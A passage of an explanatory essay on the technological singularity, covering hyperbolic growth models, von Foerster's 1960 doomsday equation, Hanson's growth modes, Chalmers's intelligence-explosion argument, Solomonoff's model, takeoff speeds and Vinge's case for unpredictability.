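where X<sub>0</sub> is the starting amount. This is a finite-time singularity, a point at which a quantity in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a definite date. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 100 years.

| φ | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time until X is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100, 107, 115, … | never |
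| 1 | 100, 100, 100, … | never |
| 1.1 | 100, 93, 87, … | about 1,490 years |
| 2 | 100, 50, 25, … | 200 years |

With φ = 2 the curve is a hyperbola. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200, so X doubles infinitely many times in 200 years. The exponential in the second row has only quadrupled by then. With even slightly increasing returns, as in the row for φ = 1.1, X still reaches infinity in a finite time, though much later.

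Kurzweil fitted a third kind of curve, a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly as in the series 100, 50, 33 and 25 years, where the nth doubling takes 100/n years. These times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so Kurzweil is right that growth rates on his curve always stay finite.

His theoretical model makes computer power proportional to knowledge, and the growth of knowledge proportional to computer power times the money spent on computing. (He solves it incorrectly. His equations imply a double exponential, but the formula he prints has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly.) He assumes that spending grows exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg asks why spending would not also depend on knowledge, since a more knowledgeable society is presumably richer.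 With any such feedback, the model would behave like the equation with φ above 1 and reach infinity at a definite date.

In a later exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any growth faster than a double exponential. So his model excludes an infinite value partly because he already considered it implausible.

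### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the University of Illinois physicist Heinz von Foerster with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They took the hyperbola literally and wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature. More people might then mean better protection and faster growth per head. They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

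N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. This corresponds to φ of about 2, so each doubling should take about half the time left until doomsday. The formula missed the estimates by about 7% on average. The authors joked that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

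At the start of 2020, the time left is 6.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives 26.6 billion people. The table compares the formula's results with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
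| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The supposedly absurd formula underestimated population for thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. Sandberg says the fit failed in about 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern, whose article appeared as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says about 1993. The dates differ because they measure different things, as the growth rate shows. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula predicted only 1.6% that year, rising to 2.1% by 1980 and 14% by 2020, but the actual rate fell. Because population had started above the curve, the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s.

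The failure was due to lower fertility, not famine or lack of space. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the causes of that decline as easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. In the economist Michael Kremer's growth model, which Sandberg summarises, more people have more ideas, better technology lets the world support more people, and income per head stays at subsistence because population absorbs every gain. Population therefore grows hyperbolically. This feedback ended once richer families stopped having more children, because better technology no longer produced more people.

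The formula could not have held until 2026 in any case. From about May 2025, it required the population to double in less than nine months, which would be impossible even if every woman and girl on Earth gave birth to twins.

Von Foerster's intentions are uncertain. The paper named an exact date, his birthday, despite giving an error of five and a half years either way. He had trained as a magician, and MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether the paper was a warning, a satire or "a mathematical parlor trick". But the paper's practical advice was serious: to stop population growth, people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate has since fallen slightly below that, though no government or committee planned this for the world as a whole.

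Most of the articles published around the date treated the prediction as a curiosity. IBTimes UK reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, speaking to ABC News, called it a provocative warning about exceptional growth and not a literal prophecy. In the same report, the demographer Peter McDonald said fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. If so, a fit to two thousand years of data did not make even a twenty-year forecast reliable. *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here's why* (Cuthbertson, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that falling fertility may bring economic stagnation.

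The predicted doomsday date can also easily be moved later. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the formula, suggests that a singularity around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if the exponent is changed to 1.17. If dates more than 70 years apart can both look acceptable, the data do little to determine when the singularity would occur.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

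Hanson read the same long history differently. In work from 1998 that Sandberg describes, he estimated world economic output over the last two million years and fitted it with a small number of exponential growth modes. They correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry:

| Mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's history, the economy grows at a nearly constant rate within each mode, and the change to the next mode takes less time than a single doubling in the old one. The history therefore contains several past singularities, in the sense of abrupt changes in the form of the economy, separated by long periods without acceleration.

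Hanson suggested that another growth mode might follow industry. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next would begin in the twenty-first century. The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming one. Another jump of that size would produce an economy that doubles every 9 to 16 days. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also doubtful as a description of the present, because it implies growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained.

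The modes fitted Hanson's data better than a hyperbola did, which is some evidence for jumps. But a model with more parameters usually fits better whether or not it is true, and three modes need at least six parameters, a size and a growth rate for each, while von Foerster's hyperbola needs three.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks. The shocks address one weakness of the doomsday equation by producing a range of possible dates. Roodman fitted the model to gross world product, the total output of all countries, from 10,000 BC onward, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. He did not believe that output would become infinite, but took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable over the long run than a century of fairly steady growth suggests. In an extended version of the model that includes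 natural resources, the economy could also collapse.

Roodman's model predicts that growth should have kept accelerating, which makes the slower growth since about 1970 unlikely. Recent data fit Hanson's model better, because it predicts steady growth until the next growth mode starts. But under his model a jump would come with almost no warning, so decades of steady growth would not be evidence against one. Data from the distant past can't settle the matter either, because nobody recorded output in 10,000 BC and the early figures are guesses that rely heavily on population.

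### Whether AI could restart the feedback

In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued that AI could repair the broken link by turning money into researchers, since a richer society could build machines that do research instead of raising more children. He called the argument very speculative in its opening note (SSC Podcast, 2019) and credited the main ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

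Sandberg found that extremely rapid growth is likely in economic models once "mental capital", the ability to do skilled work, becomes cheap to copy. In one of Hanson's models, computers at first complement human workers and raise the demand for their skills, but begin to replace them as computer prices fall. Output then doubles in months, because factories can make machines to order, while a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Wages fall with the price of computers, so most people would gain only if they owned enough capital. The intelligence explosion sense of the singularity adds the claim that machines improve their own intelligence, which these models do not require.

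In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for a roughly tenfold rise in economic growth. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, but that high confidence was unwarranted. Open questions included regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had already begun. In his *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the outcome depends on how well information can substitute for everything else in the economy. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, buyers and producers shift toward information as it gets cheaper, so the fast-growing part of the economy becomes a larger share of the whole and raises total growth. If it is below 1, people spend a shrinking share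 of their money on information as its price falls, and slow-growing sectors such as housing or personal care hold back total growth.

If the economy were approaching a singularity of this kind, productivity should be growing faster and faster. Capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

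Nordhaus's data predate current AI systems, so they cannot show whether those systems have changed the trend. Demirer and colleagues' more recent elasticity estimate for programming, 0.25, is in the range where bottlenecks limit growth. But an elasticity describes what machines can replace at a given time. An AI that could also review, design and manage would change the elasticity, and growth models are of little help in predicting when such an AI will exist.

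### Whether an exponential has a special moment

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected that no point on an exponential curve is special, because from every point past change looks slow and future change looks explosive. The bend where the curve seems to shoot upward on an ordinary graph moves when the graph covers a different period, and it disappears on a logarithmic scale.

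The algebra bears him out. For growth that doubles every year,

2<sup>t+10</sup> = 1,024 × 2<sup>t</sup>.

Ten years later, the curve is the same curve in larger units, so its shape cannot single out 2045 or any other year. Kurzweil partly concedes this. He describes the Singularity as a "nearly vertical phase" of growth, but adds that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the break exists only from the limited perspective of people today.

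Kurzweil can reply that a curve may cross a threshold that matters for reasons outside the curve, just as water warming at a steady rate boils at a particular time. The moment when $1,000 buys as much computing as a brain matters, if it matters, because of what brains can do. This is a fair answer, but it makes the date depend on a comparison with human abilities. Kelly's objection also does not apply to a hyperbola, whose doubling times add up to a particular date. The growth curve itself can supply the date only if φ is above 1, which Kurzweil rejected.

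### S-curves and the choice of data

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, expects growth to level off. He relies on the logistic curve,

X' = r(K − X)X,

where r sets the speed and K is a ceiling. While X is small, the curve looks exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, the inflexion point that some writers call the singularity, and then it slows as X approaches the ceiling.

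Kurzweil answers with the last step of his law, that single technologies level off but new ones replace them. This explains why computing outlived the vacuum tube, but the whole chain could still have a ceiling, because a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. Historical data may not reveal such a ceiling. At 1% of its ceiling, a quantity on a logistic curve still grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and that difference is well within the errors of any historical series. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but doesn't expect this to be a problem for a couple of centuries. He and Modis therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, which is hard to estimate from past growth.

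Modis and Kurzweil also drew opposite conclusions from the same data. According to Sandberg, Modis collected lists of major turning points in the history of life and technology from various sources. He assumed that the more complexity an event added, the sooner the next event would follow. A logistic curve fitted best, and it placed the present about halfway through the history of the universe. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that the rate of turning points doubles every decade. Modis objected that the lists were not independent, and he criticised Kurzweil's method and his assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

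The charge that the data are selected is serious because there is no standard measure of what counts as a turning point. People remember recent events better and know more about them, so a list that includes both the World Wide Web and the first cells will almost automatically show acceleration. Sandberg adds that authors can choose events to suit their expectations, even unintentionally, and that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit curves that contain one. One formula in his survey uses five data points to place a final cluster of revolutions in human thought at 2053. Another author fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and found that progress was fastest around 1925.

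The criticism applies much less to Kurzweil's computing data, since calculations per second and dollars are measurable. But those data describe only computers, and Kurzweil needs the turning points, or something like them, to argue that technology as a whole accelerates in the same way. Measured results can also grow much more slowly than the effort behind them. Under a rule named after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, the number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of investment, so exponentially growing budgets would produce such findings at a constant rate.

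### An infinity as a change of regime

Some economists reject any growth model that reaches infinity in finite time. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for instance, ruled out such models, along with those in which knowledge was zero at a finite date in the past. In the equation X' = aX<sup>φ</sup>, only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both conditions.

Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite values in some situations, and physicists use it everywhere else. If a growth model reaches infinity at some date, this indicates that a factor it omits will become important before then, or that another kind of growth will take over. Sandberg would judge the model by how well it fits the past and present, where its values are finite.

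This is a good defence of hyperbolic models against the charge of absurdity, but it means they can predict much less. The doomsday equation fitted nineteen centuries of population data well, and it correctly implied that such growth could not continue past the 2020s. It did not indicate that the change would begin in the 1960s, or that smaller families would cause it. The date at which a model reaches infinity is at most a limit on how long the old pattern can last, and in this case the pattern broke down about half a century earlier.

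## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

In the explosion sense of the singularity, an intelligent machine designs a more intelligent one, which designs a better one still, until machines far exceed human ability. Feedback also drove the acceleration of population growth, but that feedback depended on people, so the acceleration stopped when richer families began to have fewer children.

### Good's argument

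In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered an ultraintelligent machine, which can design a better machine than any person can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

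He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, and that a theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He asked of later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was confident about the process but declined to predict what it would produce. Most versions of the explosion argument take the same approach. They assume that human ability is one point on a much longer scale, and that the mechanism is regular enough to reason about even if the minds it produces are not.

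Good's reasoning has two gaps. His machine surpasses any one person, but it probably took a research community to build it, and a machine could outthink each member of that community without outperforming all of them together. Also, each "better" machine may be only slightly better, so even an endless series of improvements could add up to a small gain.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

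1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research.

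Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Critics such as John Searle hold that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

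Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the evolutionary argument. Our existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily, because even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who asks how hard it was must live on a planet where it did. In a later paper also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries and, partly for this reason, gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

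The second premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible because, as he points out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, but brain emulation probably isn't, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. This is a little awkward for Chalmers, since emulation is his main argument for the first premise. He answers that emulated brains on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method.

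The third premise repeats Good's argument. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by an amount δ, and each machine can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. This requires that an increase in intelligence always bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

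If AI++ is a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the sequence reaches AI++ in 49 generations, since 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would reach a limit like this. Chalmers replied that his definition of δ already excludes shrinking gains. His reply is logically correct, but the dispute then becomes whether machines can keep making gains of the size he requires.

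The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, perhaps its logarithm. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence, and adds a version that needs no general measure. This version requires some ability, such as programming, that enables a system to create other systems with more of that ability. Other abilities then grow explosively only to the extent that they increase with the first. Chalmers finds this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

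Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may choose not to build AI+, or an AI+ may see that building its successor is not in its interests. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try it, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

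Good's argument is about machines becoming better designers, but they might instead become faster ones. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' thinking time. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

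Neither a speed explosion nor an intelligence explosion implies the other. A designer may think a thousand times faster without having better ideas, and a much cleverer one may work slowly. The two explosions together are far more powerful than either alone. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes two years of thought to design, 49 generations take 98 years at human speed. If speed also doubles with each generation, the same 49 generations take just under four years.

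That would require machines about 560 trillion times as fast as the first ones, which may well be physically impossible. But even if speed levelled off at about a thousand times the original, the 49 generations would take only about four years and a month. Work that faster thinking could not shorten, such as a long experiment, would add much more time. If each generation also needed three months for such work, the total would rise to about 16 years.

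### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff's own model, which Sandberg summarises, shows more exactly where an infinity can come from. It starts when machines approach human problem-solving ability. C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines together, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI. Both C and x start at 1, and they grow according to

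C' = Rx and (ln x)' = AC.

In the first equation, spending adds machines to the community, and adds more as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing improves at a rate proportional to the community's size. The constant A is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173, so a community of the original size doubles x in four years.

Since x' = ACx and C' = Rx, it follows that x' = (A/R)CC'. Integrating this from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/2R, and substituting for x in the first equation gives

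C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

The C² makes the growth hyperbolic. Integrating from C = 1 to infinity gives the time until C is infinite:

T = (2/Ak) arctan k, where k = √(2R/A − 1).

For R = 1, k is about 3.25 and T is about 4.5 years. (Sandberg prints 4.62, but solving directly gives 4.52.) T rises to about 11 years with a tenth of the spending and about 21 years with a hundredth, so the model's date depends rather weakly on spending.

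The infinity comes from the assumption that a larger community makes computing improve faster. If x doubled every four years regardless of the community's size, C would grow exponentially and would be only about eight times its original size after 4.5 years.

The model has no allowance for research getting harder. To add one, let the rate of improvement fall as computing gets better:

(ln x)' = AC / x<sup>β</sup>.

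If β = 1, for example, once computing is twice as good, improving it at the same rate takes a community twice as large. The same steps as before show that, for large C, C grows at a rate proportional to C<sup>2/(1+β)</sup>. This exponent is above 1 whenever β is below 1, so C still becomes infinite at a definite date. At β = 1 the growth is exponential, and above that it is slower. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough.

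### Hard and soft takeoff

A hard takeoff is a transition to superintelligence that takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff is one that takes years to decades. A model can reach infinity without a hard takeoff. Solomonoff's model reaches it in 4.5 years, which would be a soft takeoff if we start counting when machines approach human ability. But the community in his model grows from a hundred times its original size to infinity in the last six weeks, so someone who starts counting then would call the same growth a hard takeoff.

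The speed of the transition matters mainly because it determines how much people could do in the meantime. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which some people remain smarter than the AIs for fifty years after the AIs reach average human intelligence. Those people could test the AIs' programming repeatedly and build institutions for cooperating with them. They could do almost none of this if the transition took a few days.

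Sandberg distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its reach, which may be one small group or the whole economy. He also describes how progress could look sudden without any feedback. Machine intelligence might rise at a steady rate from a very low level and attract little notice until it crossed the narrow human range. Machines would then overtake people in a short time, even though no machine had improved another. A fast transition alone therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has occurred.

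### Whether the easy improvements run out

In his 1998 critique of Vinge, Hanson objected to the picture of an engineer that keeps making itself 1% smarter, because it assumes that each further 1% is as hard as the last, when a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first. Schools also teach the most valuable ideas first, and factory workers gain less from each additional year of practice. Average intelligence test scores rose through the twentieth century, but not at an increasing rate. Computers had made chip designers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder.

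Chalmers answers that small differences in ability can have large effects on design. Alan Turing differs only slightly from an average person on the scale that runs from mice to AI++, yet he helped to invent the computer and the average person invents nothing comparable. This reply is incomplete because it compares people who faced the same problems, while Hanson's point is that the problems get harder as designers solve them. Chalmers argues more convincingly that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

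In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hanson called the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising test scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that test scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries. That might produce people above today's human range, but the gap would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse.

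### A surge slowed by the rest of the world

Max More, a philosopher who also took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, had no doubt that machines would reach the human level, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" to follow. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists have not yet made anyone much smarter, and he saw no clear reason why machines of the same ability should manage it at once. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise.

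He thought that a few superfast minds would make little difference, but that millions of them working together would bring impressively swift improvements. Solomonoff's model gives a reason to expect millions, because a trained machine can be copied, which spreads the high cost of training over many machines. Copying helps much less with the other delays. A million researchers still have to wait for one experiment if all their plans depend on its result. The three-month wait in the 49-generation example is a delay of this kind, and it lengthens the explosion from four years to 16 without weakening the feedback.

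### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this hypothesis rests on growth assumptions for which its defenders have given too little support. His five reasons for doubt include diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

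He also examines an argument from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a system more intelligent. Bostrom suggests that the intelligence of artificial systems has doubled about every 18 months. If the effort stayed constant, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to the systems' intelligence. Once a machine supplies the effort itself, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the square of that intelligence, so the growth is hyperbolic.

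*Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, reports his argument that recalcitrance appears to have been rising, because hardware has improved exponentially for fifty years while each improvement has added less intelligence than the one before. Thorstad is right to reject Bostrom's calculation, because a chip that is twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. But his own conclusion also depends on how intelligence is measured. In chess, for example, a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same history of chess programs can be linear in rating points and exponential in odds.

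An explosion depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the next round of research, and neither of those curves measures this. Even Yudkowsky, who has argued for the explosion more persistently than almost anyone, treats how fast intelligence would grow when reinvested as an open problem. Thorstad's objection is strong against anyone who claims to have solved that problem. But his objection is that support is missing, so better measurements of research could weaken it.

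### Three feedback loops and the evidence so far

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) tries to estimate these returns by dividing the feedback into three loops and assessing how likely progress in each is to accelerate once AI has taken over all the work.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model, about three months | about 50% |
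| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Refitting factories and printing new chips, many months | about 65% |
| Chip production | All work needed to build and run chip factories | Building factories, years | about 80% |

The researchers expect AI to automate the loops in this order. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two together and 90% for all three. They call these estimates, which exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, very rough.

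Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. This is the same threshold as β = 1 in the extended Solomonoff model, where each doubling of total effort eventually yields 1/β doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking effort. Its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a slowdown. At 1.2, if research effort rises in step with the quality of the software, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before, and after a thousandfold improvement progress would be only about three times as fast as at the start. At 3.6 each doubling takes 61% as long as the last. At 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, so progress soon slows sharply.

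How far an explosion could go depends on physical limits. Forethought estimates that better software alone could raise effective computing power, a measure that treats software improvements as extra hardware, by a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup>. That equals about twelve years of progress at the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year. With all three loops, the estimated factor is about 10<sup>23</sup>, or 10<sup>32</sup> if machines in space capture all the Sun's energy.

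One of Forethought's scenarios at first resembles More's surge. Neither software nor chip research is enough to cause acceleration, so progress depends on building factories and starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It then speeds up until effective computing doubles in months or less. In a faster scenario, a software explosion over a few months produces technology that shortens the delays in the other two loops. More's objection therefore applies mainly to the early stages, since machines that can build factories quickly would remove some of the delays it relies on.

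These estimates are for a time when AI has fully automated the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) finds that the current loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Both findings can be right, because a loop may be weak while it depends on human researchers and become much stronger once it doesn't.

A feedback loop can stay weak even when machines do much of the research. Suppose machines take over work that used to fill a quarter of the time, and each task has to wait for the one before it. Even if the machines did their share instantly, the research would take 75% as long as before, so it would go only about 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace this way, machines would have to instantly do work that used to fill half the time. This calculation ignores any improvement in the quality of the research, and better-chosen experiments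 might matter more than the time saved.

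## The singularity as a limit on what humans can predict

In the prediction sense, the singularity is a point beyond which people today cannot foresee what happens. This is a claim about human knowledge, so neither a growth curve nor a feedback loop can establish it by itself. For example, if every intelligence explosion ended in the same way, people could predict the end even if they could not follow the steps. Vinge based his argument for this claim on the nature of minds above the human level, and in 1998 the other participants in Hanson's exchange challenged almost every step of it.

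### Degrees of predictability

The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen commentators, asked what "unknowable" meant and took it to mean "unpredictable". He pointed out that hardly anything people forecast is as certain as the sunrise, and considered an event predictable to some degree if some of its possible outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

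The standard measure of uncertainty, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, turns this into a scale. If the outcomes have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

The table applies it to an event with four possible outcomes.

| Probabilities of the four outcomes | Uncertainty (bits) |
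|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.85 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 |

Only the first row is unpredictable in Nielsen's sense. In the third, the forecaster has halved the uncertainty by ruling out two outcomes but still has no idea which of the other two will happen.

Unequal probabilities are easy to write down, so they need evidence to support them. We can check a weather forecaster's record to see whether it rained on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. We can't do this for the singularity, which would happen at most once, so forecasts of what follows it have to rest on reasons instead of a track record.

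Strong unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know anything useful about the world after the threshold. Someone who defends it has to say that no probabilities are justified, which is more radical than saying that all outcomes are equally likely. Assigning equal probabilities leads to a contradiction, because the results depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the two outcomes are that humans survive and that they don't, the chance of survival is one half. If survival is then divided into "on Earth only" and "elsewhere too", there are three outcomes, and the chance of survival becomes two thirds.

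Weak unpredictability is the claim that the world after the threshold is much harder to foresee than the future has been in the past. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post to the Extropians list, points out that people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out. According to the post, Vinge was worried about something worse than wrong predictions, which was being "unable to imagine possibilities at all". A forecaster who assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes should also reserve some probability for outcomes not on the list. In these terms, Vinge expected the unlisted outcomes to account for far more of the total probability than they ever had.

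Unimagined possibilities still leave some questions answerable. For example, either some humans will be alive in 2200 or none will, and those two answers cover every case, however strange the world is by then. Unimagined possibilities cause the most difficulty for questions that ask for detail, such as how people will spend their days or what goals the most powerful organisations will have.

A further distinction, which Bostrom drew in his 1998 comment, is between foreseeing events and grasping what it would be like to live through them. We might know that a future civilisation will fill its territory with intensely happy minds and still have no idea how such happiness feels. Similarly, a woman who has been deaf from birth can predict when a concert audience will applaud without knowing what the music is like. Bostrom accepted that superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to us as we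 are to goldfish in this respect, but denied that this would stop us from predicting much of their behaviour. (He thought their values would be the best guide to it.)

### Vinge's argument

The argument grew out of a problem in writing fiction. Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists raise by linking him to a computer. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to have the same treatment, but Vinge later recalled that he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that he couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else.

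A fictional character cannot say anything cleverer than the author can think of. An author can write a character who merely thinks faster by spending a week on a remark that the character makes in a second, but even unlimited time may not be enough if the character has a better kind of mind.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge writes that the same problem affects writers of "hard" science fiction in general, who try to work out the consequences of technology carefully. They could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future. He thought it was now so near that even a story about an empire of a few planets belonged to an era they could not describe. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he got around the problem by changing the laws of nature so that superhuman intelligence is impossible in some zones of the galaxy.

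The argument behind the "opaque wall" can be set out in four steps:

1. After the threshold, minds more intelligent than any human will decide the course of events.
2. To foresee what a mind will choose, one has to be able to think at its level.
3. No human alive today can think at a level above the human one.
4. So no human alive today can foresee the course of events after the threshold.

The experience of novelists supports the second premise less than it seems to, because a story needs dialogue, motives and a plot, while a forecast may need only a number or a yes or no. In the email discussion that Finney and colleagues preserve, Damien Sullivan wrote that if a singularity is whatever leaves a science-fiction writer unable to imagine stories, then people dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" would count as one, even if an economist watching it recorded only a modest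 rise in national output. The economist's forecast might still be right.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, but only for people as they are now. On the email list, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is a horizon that people never reach, because they see further as their minds improve. People whose minds don't improve may think the others crossed it long ago. Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better term for someone who became greater than human. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too large for the ordinary flexibility of the human mind to accommodate.

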